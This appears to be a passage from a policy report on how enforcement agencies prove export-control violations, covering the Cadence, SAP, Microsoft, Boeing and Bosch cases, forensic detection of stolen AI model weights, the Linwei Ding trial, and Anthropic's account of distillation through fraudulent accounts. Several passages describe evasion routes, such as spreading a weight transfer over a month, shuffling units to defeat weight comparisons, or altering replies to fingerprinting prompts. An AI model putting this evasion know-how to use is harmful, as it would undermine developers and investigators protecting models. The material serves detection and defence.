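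In the meantime, Cadence had let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity and obtained written assurances about how it would use the products. But in October 2020 the head of CSCC had told a Cadence executive in a message that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", Phytium's Chinese name.

An engineering director explained that he would hand over the chip designs by moving the customer's entries in Cadence's system from CSCC to Phytium and updating the contacts, many of whom were already listed under CSCC. BIS included this database change in what it charged as a transfer within China. The charge relied on General Prohibition Ten, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has already exported it illegally. The emails about the change were valuable evidence because the items were already in China. In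 January 2021, a manager said that CSCC and Phytium were "the same customer" and sent both companies' audit letters to one man in a single email.

### Downloads after the customer was cut off

The last three charges against Cadence needed far less evidence. Three customers kept downloading software after BIS put them on the Entity List: the Russian chipmaker Mikron, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei. Cadence had procedures for ending business with newly listed customers, but gaps in its systems left the downloads available.

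According to BIS, Huawei's downloads ran from 29 May 2019 to 14 April 2021 and SMIC's from 28 April to 16 December 2021. SMIC's downloads began about two months after BIS's subpoena reached Cadence. An investigation into one customer evidently did not lead the company to stop another from downloading in the same way.

The three companies never received the licence keys needed to run most of what they had downloaded. BIS still treated the downloads as exports and charged them under a provision that does not require proof of knowledge. The download date, the customer's account and the listing date could prove most of such a charge. Proving the violations in the 56 earlier exports required years of correspondence because the customer's name was false.

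Cadence paid about $140.6 million in total, after each agency credited the company's payments to the other, and accepted three years' probation. Prosecutors reduced the fine for cooperation but withheld full credit because the company had not proactively obtained certain employee communications or arranged interviews with some staff in China. The records it did produce came from outside China. A foreign subsidiary's files can therefore be both the most relevant evidence and the hardest to get.

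Cadence is in one respect an easier case than one in which the customer only downloads software, because 70% of the exports by value were hardware. That hardware led to the delivery addresses, repair orders and technicians' visits that tied the customer to the campus.

### SAP: Iranian addresses in the download records

SAP, a German business software company, admitted in April 2021 to thousands of illegal exports to Iran between 2010 and 2017. US sanctions restrict almost all exports of American goods, technology and services to Iran, so investigators mainly had to show that users were there, not that any particular user was on a list.

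The evidence came from internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Databases match these addresses to countries, usually accurately enough to tell Iran from Turkey. In its non-prosecution agreement with SAP, the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) counted 25,354 downloads to Iran. SAP's servers delivered 19,567, and an American content delivery company, which distributes files for other firms, delivered the other 5,787.

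Fourteen front companies accounted for 24,634 of these downloads. They were registered outside Iran and bought the software through SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The paperwork could therefore show a sale to a company outside Iran while the server delivered the software to Iran. The remaining 720 downloads came from 31 other customers, mostly multinationals with lawful businesses elsewhere.

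The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, used SAP's internal papers to establish what its managers knew, which IP addresses could not show. According to OFAC (2021), audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that SAP did not screen its customers' IP addresses. The company's Executive Board learned of the problem in 2010. Internal messages showed that some managers oversaw sales to the front companies knowing that the software would go on to Iran, and in one instance SAP staff travelled there to secure sales. Some resellers advertised their Iranian connections on their websites.

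Whistleblowers complained about the front companies from 2011 onwards, but SAP failed to investigate properly. It began blocking downloads by location in July 2015, although its content delivery company had been able to do so for years. SAP started an internal investigation in 2017 and reported itself to the Department of Justice and OFAC that September, eleven years after the first audit warning.

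About 2,360 users in Iran had access to cloud services run by American companies that SAP had bought, and did not need to download anything. BIS would have had difficulty treating this use as an export under its long-standing view of hosted software. But the Iran sanctions also cover services, so OFAC could treat the sale of a cloud subscription as a violation without proving that any software had moved. It counted eight such sales among its 190 apparent violations. OFAC's total is much smaller than the Department of Justice's because OFAC counted sales rather than downloads or users.

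Prosecutors agreed not to charge SAP, which gave up $5.14 million in revenue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of Its Software Products* (2021) puts the combined penalties from the three agencies at more than $8 million.

The download count is probably too low because a user in Tehran can appear to be in another country by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a computer elsewhere. The method also works much less well for China, where most software customers are lawful. Cadence could not have determined from an address in Changsha whether the user worked for NUDT or for a nearby company.

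### Microsoft: listed customers behind resellers

Microsoft's 2023 case also involved resellers, but Microsoft had trouble establishing who its customers were as well as where they were. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019 in which Microsoft companies sold or activated software, or provided related services, for people under sanctions or users in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea. Resellers did not always tell Microsoft who the final customer was. Microsoft's screening also missed some names in Cyrillic and some subsidiaries of sanctioned companies.

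Finding these violations required comparing the customers in past sales records with sanctions lists and ownership information. Microsoft did this itself and reported the results. Server logs alone would have been of limited use, since whether a licence activation in Moscow is suspicious depends on who activated it.

BIS brought a smaller case against Microsoft over seven transactions in 2016 and 2017, in which employees of its Russian subsidiary used unlisted parties to arrange software licences for two organisations on the Entity List, a state shipbuilder and a government construction agency. OFAC described a similar evasion, in which employees in Russia placed orders under a pseudonym after Microsoft had rejected a customer connected with a sanctioned construction company. Using a false name after a refusal is strong evidence of knowledge, as it was at Cadence, though it implicates the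 local staff more clearly than their American managers. Microsoft paid OFAC and BIS a little over $3.3 million in total.

### Boeing and Senbol: files that people could open from abroad

Boeing agreed in February 2024 to pay $51 million over 199 alleged violations of the State Department's arms export rules, which are separate from the EAR. The State Department suspended $24 million of the penalty so that Boeing could spend it on compliance. Some of the allegations concerned Boeing's digital library of technical data. Between 2013 and 2017, three employees in China downloaded controlled files from it 25 times, including data on F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighter aircraft.

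Boeing employed these users, so it could identify them by matching the accounts to its personnel files, and it could match the downloads to the offices where they worked. The only other facts to establish were that the files were controlled and that no licence covered these employees. The State Department could bring a civil case without showing that anyone meant to help China.

Boeing disclosed all the violations voluntarily. An outsider would have had little chance of noticing them, because the downloads were between Boeing's own computers and accounts it had opened for its staff. The evidence came from the access controls that should have stopped the employees.

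An intruder with an accomplice can make such records misleading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year lists a 15-month prison sentence for Yuksel Senbol, who ran a front company in Florida and was convicted of fraud and export offences involving US Air Force technical data. According to the Department of Justice, she installed software that let a co-conspirator control her computer and open military drawings available only to computers inside the United States.

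The server hosting the drawings would have recorded a login by a permitted account from an American address. An investigator needed evidence from Senbol's computer or her dealings with the others to discover the release. Her case shows that the person looking at the screen may not be at the location in the login record.

### Bosch: foreign products under American rules

The German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty after misunderstanding what American law covers. *Bosch Agrees To Pay $36 Million Penalty To BIS* (Diaz, 2026) reports that between September 2020 and September 2024, Bosch supplied Huawei and its affiliates with about $72.4 million of automotive software and tiny mechanical sensors of a kind common in phones, watches and cars. Bosch exported the sensors from outside the United States.

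The foreign-made products sold to Huawei still needed an American licence because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign products made with American technology or equipment. An investigator in such a case needs production records to trace the item back to the American technology, and sales records to identify the customer. The recipient was easy to identify in this case because Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and used its own name.

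Bosch reported its own violations and cooperated. BIS imposed a penalty of about $36.2 million and credited against it about $3.6 million of profits that Bosch surrendered to the Department of Justice. BIS's head of enforcement said the company had several chances to notice the problem. That is evidence of carelessness, which is weaker than the evidence of concealment at Cadence. The published total combines software with sensors, so the case offers little guidance on proving a transfer of software alone.

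### The Dutch conviction of a former ASML engineer

In July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. He had worked for the chipmaker NXP and for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest chip patterns. The court found that he had breached sanctions by sharing sensitive files with a contact in Russia and giving technical help to set up chip production there.

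He had access to the files through his work. A company's log of an authorised engineer opening a technical document would not in itself look suspicious, and the crime was passing on copies. In court he admitted copying files and sending them to Russia, though he denied wrongdoing. His admission made it much easier to prove how the files got there than it would have been from network records.

The investigation apparently began with information from the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, which would make it the clearest example here of a case that started outside the company. An intelligence service watching Russian procurement can notice the recipient first and work back to the source, whereas a company's audit starts with its own files.

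The charge also suited the evidence because sanctions on Russia forbid various kinds of technical assistance as well as the export of listed items. Advice on building a production line could therefore count toward the violation, along with the files. An American prosecutor relying only on the EAR would have had to focus on what controlled technology the advice contained.

### How the authorities learned of each case

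| Case | How it came to light | Proof of the transfer | Proof of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, sales to NUDT | Internal review in 2020, not reported; BIS subpoena in 2021, for reasons not made public | Sales and delivery records, portal accounts, emailed licence keys | Emails about the false name, compliance warnings, failed credit checks |
| Cadence, listed customers | Charged together with the NUDT case | Dated downloads compared with the Entity List | Not required |
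| SAP | Self-disclosure, after years of audits and whistleblower complaints | IP addresses and download records | Audit reports, managers' messages, travel to Iran |
| Microsoft | Self-disclosure after a review of past sales | Sales and activation records compared with sanctions lists | Orders under substitute names |
| Boeing | Self-disclosure | Downloads matched to employees and workplaces | Not required for the civil settlement |
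| Bosch | Self-disclosure | Sales to a named customer; origin of the production technology | Missed opportunities to notice the problem |
| Former ASML engineer | Apparently intelligence | Copied files and the engineer's admission | His dealings with the recipient in Russia |

In four of the six principal cases, the authorities learned of the matter from the company involved. Even in the Cadence case, the company's lawyers had found the connection before BIS's subpoena arrived. SAP's first warnings came from audits and whistleblowers, but they went to managers, not to the government, and nothing happened for years.

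Parallel investigations helped agencies build cases more than discover them. After BIS had gathered Cadence's records, a federal grand jury issued its own subpoena in November 2023, and prosecutors received everything BIS already had. SAP dealt with three agencies over much the same facts. Each agency applied different rules, so the same downloads could support several kinds of liability.

Automatic logs can show when a file moved and which account received it, but investigators have mostly needed human correspondence to show who was behind a front company and who knew about it. They may be less able to rely on correspondence as employees move their conversations to apps that delete messages automatically. Cadence's plea agreement requires the company to have a policy on preserving records from such apps.

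### What the small number of cases can mean

The number of known cases depends on both how many violations occur and how often someone finds them, so this short list does not show that companies rarely break these rules. Ten known cases could be half of 20 violations or 1% of 1,000.

Some evidence supports the lower number. Large software companies now screen customers and block downloads by location, which SAP did not do before 2015. Cadence routinely cut off newly listed customers. Three of them could still download software, but most of it was useless to them without the keys. Companies also have reason to fear penalties as large as Cadence's.

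However, the length of the violations suggests that detection was poor. SAP's Iranian downloads continued for more than seven years, Microsoft's sales for nearly seven, Cadence's sales to NUDT for more than five after the listing, and Bosch's exports for four. Authorities with good means of noticing such conduct should have caught at least some of these companies earlier. The known cases are also biased towards long violations, which give people more chances to find them. Short ones may be more common and less visible.

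Government inspections are designed for goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its officers completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after a shipment. Such a visit would not reveal that someone in the building had emailed a chip design to Shanghai. Of the nine criminal sentences that BIS lists between 2 October and 15 November 2024, only Senbol's concerned technical data. The others involved items such as guns and drones for Mexico, aircraft parts, toxins and a machine tool for Russia.

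The known cases also over-represent large companies with compliance departments, such as SAP, Microsoft, Boeing and Bosch, which earn enough from lawful business to want good relations with the US government. They had records to search and lawyers to advise them that disclosure would reduce the penalty. A small reseller that keeps no download logs might not discover its violation, and a front company has no reason to report one. The known cases may therefore make intangible transfers look better documented than they usually are.

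It may also make simple checks look more useful than they are. SAP's violations were noticeable because an Iranian address was suspicious for almost any customer. Cadence's last three charges depended on customers downloading under their own names. A company searching its logs will find cases like these before it finds a user with a false name and an address in a permitted country.

Research on Europe supports the same conclusion. In *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (2019), Sibylle Bauer and Mark Bromley of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe shortages of specialised investigators and prosecutors, difficulty in proving intent and obstacles to using intelligence in open court. A country with these problems could report few convictions however many violations its companies committed. The Rotterdam case was easier to prove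 than most because the defendant admitted sending the files.

*The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-proliferation Efforts*, a 2018 SIPRI report by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, explains that customs checks are of little help with software and technology transfers, so authorities rely more on company visits and compliance audits. EU governments have also differed over how the rules apply to data in the cloud, so the same conduct could be recorded as a violation in one member state and go unexamined in another.

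BIS could get better evidence by comparing a year of download records from a random sample of software exporters with the Entity List. It could then estimate how often listed customers download software under their own names. The estimate would miss front companies, but it would not depend on which companies choose to report their own violations, as the present record largely does.

### No public case yet on rented AI chips alone

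By early December 2026, no published enforcement case appeared to be based only on remote access to AI chips. The three landmark cases in BIS's annual report concern chipmaking equipment from Applied Materials, Cadence's design tools, and the servers in the Super Micro indictment, which prosecutors say physically went to China. Suspicions about Megaspeed involve both remote access and possible diversion of the chips themselves.

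This absence is weak evidence about how providers behave, because there was usually no violation to charge before the November 2026 remote access rule, and that rule is barely two weeks old.

SAP's cloud subscriptions are the closest precedent among these cases, but OFAC had much less to prove than BIS would under the remote access rule. OFAC could rely on a ban on services to Iran and on users who connected from there, while the customer in a BIS case might connect from Singapore. The Cadence investigation shows how a supplier's correspondence can expose a false customer, but no court has yet decided whether a cloud provider's records are enough to prove the other elements of a violation.

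## Proving that model weights were copied or sent abroad

The investigators in the Cadence case had years of emails about one customer. Someone investigating whether an AI model's weights were copied may start with much less, perhaps an unusual entry in a storage log or a foreign model whose answers resemble the original's. Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier example has an unpublished model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and a copy seems to have reached a rented server in Germany. The investigator has to find out whether somebody read the file, whether a copy left the developer's systems, and who received it. If a similar model later appears in China, the investigator also has to find out whether it derives from the developer's. These questions depend on evidence from different records, so answering one rarely answers another.

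### Whether somebody read the file

A storage system can log the account, machine, time and amount of data for every read of a file. Reads of the weights are routine, because each server that runs the model loads them when it starts. The investigator therefore compares the log with the developer's schedule of computing jobs. A read by a machine that had no reason to run the model deserves attention, as does one by an engineer who works on billing. Developers often split the weights into many files, and an account that read all of them is more suspicious than one that read a single file.

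If the developer encrypts the stored weights, a separate system usually manages the keys and logs each request to use one. Investigators can check the storage log against these entries, since someone who altered one log may not have had access to the other. The entries also help to show whether the copy was usable, because the weights cannot be read from the encrypted file without the key.

A log with no suspicious reads is weak evidence that the weights weren't copied until the investigator confirms that the system was set to record reads at the time. Even a complete log of reads can miss copying by other routes. A server running the model holds the decrypted weights in memory, so an intruder who controls it can copy them without a new read or key request. Someone could also copy the weights from a backup, which may have a separate log or none.

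### Whether a copy left the developer's systems

At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Storing each parameter at 16 bits would double the time, and reducing it to 4 bits would halve the time but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

| Sending speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Ordinary traffic of similar size |
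|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Copying between data centres |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | A large backup |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | A busy office |
| 3.1 megabits per second | 30 days | One video stream |

Network equipment can keep flow records, which show the two addresses, the time and the number of bytes sent, but not the content. Whether a terabyte transfer stands out in these records depends on the sending machines' normal traffic. A group of servers that answers 1,000 users at once, writing 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second for each, sends about 1.6 megabits of text per second at 4 bytes per token. Even if web formatting and encryption made the traffic fifty times larger, it would reach only 80 megabits per second. A steady gigabit per second from those servers to an unfamiliar address in Germany would be obvious to anyone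 who checked the records.

The same flow is easy to miss at a developer that regularly sends new models to its data centres. Releasing a model to 20 sites moves 20 terabytes, and a twenty-first copy looks like the others, so the investigator has to compare the destinations with a list of approved sites. A thief could also hide the transfer by spreading it over a month, at about 33 gigabytes a day. If the developer stores its weights with a cloud company and the thief rents space from the same company, the copy may never cross the developer's network, and only the cloud company would have a record of it.

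Since the traffic is normally encrypted, the investigator usually has to match records by size and time. Suppose the storage log shows one account reading the full terabyte of weights between 01:10 and 03:23, and the flow records show slightly more than a terabyte leaving for Germany in the same period. Neither record would prove much alone, but together they are difficult to explain innocently.

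Someone can also copy a terabyte to a portable drive, which produces no network traffic. To detect this, the investigator needs endpoint records, in which monitoring software on a laptop or server logs the programs people run, the files they create and the devices they plug in. The absence of a large flow therefore rules out a fast transfer over the monitored connection, but not copying to a drive, a slow transfer or the use of an unmonitored route.

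### Who received it

A destination address usually leads to a hosting company, and the investigator needs to know which customer used that address. Besides its account records, the company may have a log of later downloads from the server. That log could be the most important record, because the legality of the export may depend on who eventually obtained the copy.

If investigators can search the recipient's computers, they may find the file itself. They can compute its hash, a short value that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches the original's, that shows the two files are identical without any statistical analysis. But the hashes no longer match once the recipient has trained the model further, even slightly.

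When the host has no download log, the investigator knows that the weights reached Germany but not whether they went further. Someone in Shanghai may have downloaded them the next day, or the weights may have stayed on the server until the rental ended.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The closest case to have gone to trial is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took documents describing the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. He did not take model weights, but prosecutors faced many of the questions that a theft of weights would raise.

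According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. His job entitled him to see such material, so opening it was not suspicious.

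Google was already logging employees' file transfers and had an alert for cases in which someone's badge and login appeared in different places. According to The Wire China's coverage of the trial, one system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded 6 million events a day. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting had stripped out details, such as the author and original folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive material.

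Google had a chance to discover the earlier copying in December 2023, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he was not planning to leave, signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and did not mention the earlier uploads. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, while a colleague scanned his badge at the office in California. Google did not act on the mismatch between his badge records and his laptop's location.

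Three weeks later someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI obtained a warrant for his accounts in January and found the files there. So Google had held good evidence of the copying for up to 19 months without noticing it. The logs were useful once someone had a reason to search for one employee's name, but much less useful for detecting the copying in the first place.

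A theft of weights might be easier to notice than a theft of documents like Ding's, because weights are much larger. Ding's uploads included 4,374 screenshots, which at a megabyte each would total less than 5 gigabytes, or about 0.5% of the terabyte in the example above, and nobody could copy a trillion parameters through a notes application. But an engineer has few legitimate reasons to send hundreds of PDF files to a personal account, while the developer's own systems routinely move weights in bulk. A theft of weights could therefore be mistaken for normal traffic.

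In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no sign that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", but he had finished most of the copying by then.

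The theft convictions stood even though, according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that his lawyer told the jury he "never used them, he never transferred them". Proof that the files had left Google and evidence of his plans for them were enough to convict him of theft.

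The Commerce Department took part in the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, but prosecutors did not charge an export offence. That charge would have required proof that the documents were controlled, and that Ding had taken them abroad or released them to someone who needed a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes evidence that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but does not give the location of the download. He spent part of that month in China and part in California. The location could be decisive in an export case, though it hardly matters in a trade-secret case.

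Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four investment entities under a law against trade-secret theft (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). The investment entities had links to the incubator that gave Ding's company its first funding. China objected to the sanctions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The government could impose them without proving to a jury that any of the five had received a file.

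### Comparing two sets of weights

Sometimes the best evidence is a model that appears elsewhere. Suppose a company in Shanghai publishes the weights of a new model, and a developer in California suspects that the model began as a copy of its own. The hashes differ because the company has at least trained the model further, but the developer can still compare the two models' weights statistically.

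*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) introduced a family of such comparisons, which rely on how training begins. Developers fill a new model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. Two developers who start from separate random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use the same design and data. If a developer instead starts from a copy of another model's weights, much of the resemblance survives further training.

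The test has to rule out resemblance by chance. A language model contains layers of small computing units, and the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. In two unrelated models, unit 500 in a layer of one should therefore resemble unit 500 in the same layer of the other no more than it resembles any other unit there, whereas in a copy, units in the same position should match.

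The investigator measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again, repeating the shuffle 999 times. Suppose the original order gives a closer match than every shuffled version. If the models were unrelated, the chance of a result at least this strong would be 1 in 1,000, which is called the p-value. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows that these p-values are exact under its assumptions about the models' design and training, whatever data the developers used.

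In a trial on all 210 possible pairs of 21 models with public weights, the tests correctly identified every related pair. They remained effective when one of the models had gone through extensive further training. The investigator can also choose the rate of false alarms. A threshold of 1% would wrongly flag about two out of 210 unrelated pairs, which is too many for a serious accusation, but a threshold of one in a million is possible if the test has enough statistical power. The exact p-values do not limit the chance of missing a real copy. The evidence on that error comes from the trial on known models.

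A thief who knows about the test can defeat its simple version by shuffling the units before publishing the model. The researchers therefore developed a second test, which feeds the same text to both models and pairs up the units that respond alike, wherever they are, so that shuffling no longer hides the match. It also works when the two models have different designs, and it can identify which parts of one model are related to the other, which would help if the Shanghai company kept only some of the original layers. However, the second test relies on observed performance instead of the exact guarantee.

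Each test requires the weights of both models. The Californian developer has its own weights and can download the Shanghai company's if the company publishes them. If the company keeps its weights private, investigators need its cooperation, a search warrant enforceable in China, or a test that uses only the model's answers.

### Testing a model through its answers

How much an investigator can learn by querying a model depends partly on what the service returns. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes services that return only text from those that also return the probabilities of individual tokens. The probabilities are more informative, because two models can give the same answer while assigning very different probabilities to the alternatives. But the suspect company decides whether its service returns probabilities.

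A developer can watermark a model before anyone steals it by training it to respond in a distinctive way to secret prompts. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this training is expensive and may make the model worse. The alternative is a fingerprint, a pattern that the model already has. The paper's method uses fingerprints to produce a set of possible ancestors with a statistical guarantee. This suits an investigator who suspects that a model is a copy but does not know which of several models it came from.

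Another method uses the order of a model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the tendency of language models to memorise recent training text better than earlier text. If the Californian developer shuffled its data at random before training, an unrelated model's memorisation would not follow that order, even if it was trained on many of the same passages. A suspect model that has memorised the later passages better than the earlier ones therefore probably descends from the developer's training run.

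This gives an exact test of whether a model is independent of the developer's, and the researchers also devised one that works on a model's text without access to the model itself. Both tests need the developer's training data and a record of the order in which it was used. Developers may be reluctant to give these to a court or a foreign government because of copyright disputes and commercial secrecy. The tests are also expensive, since they require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models for comparison. A developer could run the test privately and present the result, but the defendant would want to examine the data behind it.

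*Stemma* (2026) describes a more recent test that needs only text from the suspect model. The investigator builds a fingerprint from the original model's internal scores for possible next tokens, then sends questions to the suspect model and examines the replies. The test allows for ordinary changes to a model after copying, but it assumes that the operator does not adapt the model or the service to evade it, for example by detecting the questions and altering the replies.

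That assumption is reasonable when a company has been careless about a licence, but much less safe when the company knows it has a stolen model, especially after researchers have published the method. A negative result from questioning the model is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and the investigator should keep the test questions secret for as long as possible. The operator can also replace the model between two rounds of tests, so the investigator needs dated copies of the replies.

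### What a match leaves open

Suppose the comparison with the Shanghai model gives a p-value of one in a billion. The developer can be confident that the two models are related, but the comparison can't show how they came to be related. The weights in Shanghai would be the same whether an employee sold the file, an intruder took it, or the developer's managers supplied it under a secret agreement.

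A test for independence can show that two models share an origin but not which was copied, so the direction of copying may need separate proof. If both companies built on the same published model, they may have done nothing wrong, so the investigator also has to test the suspect model against published models that both are likely to have used. If the Californian developer has dated intermediate versions from training, going back to the initial random weights, and the Shanghai company has none, the developer's account is much more credible.

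The match can narrow down when somebody copied the weights. Developers save versions of a model during training. If the suspect model most closely resembles a version saved on 3 March, somebody probably copied it on or after that day, and must have done so before the suspect model appeared. If it appeared on 20 September, the investigator has about six and a half months of logs to search. A developer could in principle put a different watermark in the copy at each data centre, and a match would then point to the data centre the file leaked from, but not to the person who took it.

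A match is therefore most useful for reopening the earlier questions. It gives investigators a recipient and a period, and perhaps grounds for a subpoena to the German host. They can work back from the recipient in Shanghai to the person who moved the file, much as Google could find Ding's earlier uploads once it heard about his company. If nobody kept the logs, the developer may be able to prove that a company has its model even though no one can prove that a particular person exported it.

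Theft is possible even without a match. The Shanghai company could keep the stolen model on its own servers, use it to write training examples, and publish a different model trained on those examples. The published weights would contain no copied numbers.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It does not require stolen weights, because anyone with an account can ask a model questions and save the replies.

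In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the accounts used services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

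Traffic volume would have been useless for detecting this. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would total about 128 gigabytes of text, or roughly 5 megabytes per account on average. Anthropic looked instead at the accounts' prompts and their behavior as a group. Many accounts sent variations of the same prompt, focused on skills such as coding and using software tools. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is valuable for training another model.

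Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, data attached to the requests and details of the customers' technical infrastructure. Other companies had observed the same activity in some cases. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. At Moonshot, data from the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax activity matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

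This evidence is stronger on who sent the questions than on what happened to the answers. Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports tighter export controls, and its post includes neither the underlying logs nor a reply from any of the accused. The resellers also mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers, so linking one request to a laboratory does not prove that every request from the same network came from that laboratory. The DeepSeek figure is small enough that it could reflect ordinary testing of a rival's product, although the requests for step-by-step reasoning fit training better. To prove that the answers were used to train a particular model, an investigator would need the accused company's training data or reliable tests of the finished model.

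The tests described above can help to separate distillation from copied weights if investigators obtain the suspect's weights. A model that began with its own random starting weights and learned from Claude's answers should appear independent when the weights are compared. Tests based on answers are harder to interpret because a model trained to imitate another may also reproduce some of its habits. If the answers match but the weights appear independent, that would suggest distillation.

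The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But distillation is hard to describe as a transfer of weights, because the customer receives only text and the new model's weights come from the customer's own training. Anthropic described the activity as a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

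## Finding out who is using a rented cluster

Anthropic could study millions of prompts when it traced accounts to Chinese laboratories, but a cloud provider that rents out a whole cluster may see little more than whether the chips are in use. It therefore has to identify the customer from company documents, payments and account records. The Malaysian operator deals with the Singapore subsidiary only through a reseller. It can collect some of this evidence before it signs a contract, but login records won't exist until the customer starts work.

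### The checks and how they fail

The provider should first check the customer's legal name, company number, address, directors and date of formation against the official companies register, because the customer could have altered its own copies of the registration documents. This catches an invented company or a false address, but not a front company, which is usually properly registered with a real address and a local director.

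The provider next identifies the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and its ultimate parent, on which the licence requirement may depend. The provider traces the shareholders upwards one company at a time. If the Singapore customer belongs to a Hong Kong holding company, which in turn belongs to a company in Hangzhou, two register searches may be enough. The search fails if a nominee holds the shares for someone else, or if the chain passes through a country with closed registers. An owner can also sell the company on paper and keep control through a loan or private agreement. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore have suppliers collect the names of directors and top executives as well as shareholders. A director who also works for the Hangzhou company would be a reason to look further, even if the share register showed no link.

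Payments can expose a hidden owner because a large cluster is expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips cost about $17.5 million a year, and a new company with little capital needs outside money to cover that. The provider can see which account paid, and should ask about a payment from an unknown company in Shenzhen. But a Chinese parent company can lend the money to its subsidiary, which then pays from its own account in Singapore. The provider sees only the subsidiary's payment, and tracing the loan would take a bank or a financial investigator.

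When a reseller is involved, the provider also needs the contracts further down the chain. Suppose the operator leases 1,000 chips to the reseller on 1 June, and the reseller leases 1,000 chips to the Singapore company on 3 June. The matching quantities and close dates suggest that the reseller already had its customer, and the operator could have asked who it was. Resellers have a commercial reason not to answer, since the operator might approach the customer directly. A reseller can also divide the cluster among several tenants, so that no two contracts match. If a tenant splits its order between providers, each provider sees only part of the order unless they share customer data.

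A customer may be renting a cluster to do work for an undisclosed client. For example, a locally owned software consultancy in Singapore might rent the cluster in its own name, pay with its own money, and use the chips to train a model for a company in Beijing. It would pass every check described so far, because everything it told the provider about itself is true. The provider has to ask whom the work is for. Even then, it may be unclear whether a client that receives only the finished model has had "indirect access" to the computing power under the November 2026 remote access rule.

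Once a customer is using the cluster, the provider can check which countries people log in from. Regular logins from Hangzhou to a supposedly Singaporean company's account need an explanation. As in the SAP case, this works best against careless users, because others can use a virtual private network to appear to be in Singapore. Working hours don't help, since Singapore, Malaysia and China share a time zone. Holidays are slightly more useful. Most Chinese offices close for about a week from 1 October while Singapore works normally, so an account that falls quiet that week may have staff in China. However, this doesn't show that the customer is a Chinese company, since a German company's engineers in Shanghai would take the same holiday.

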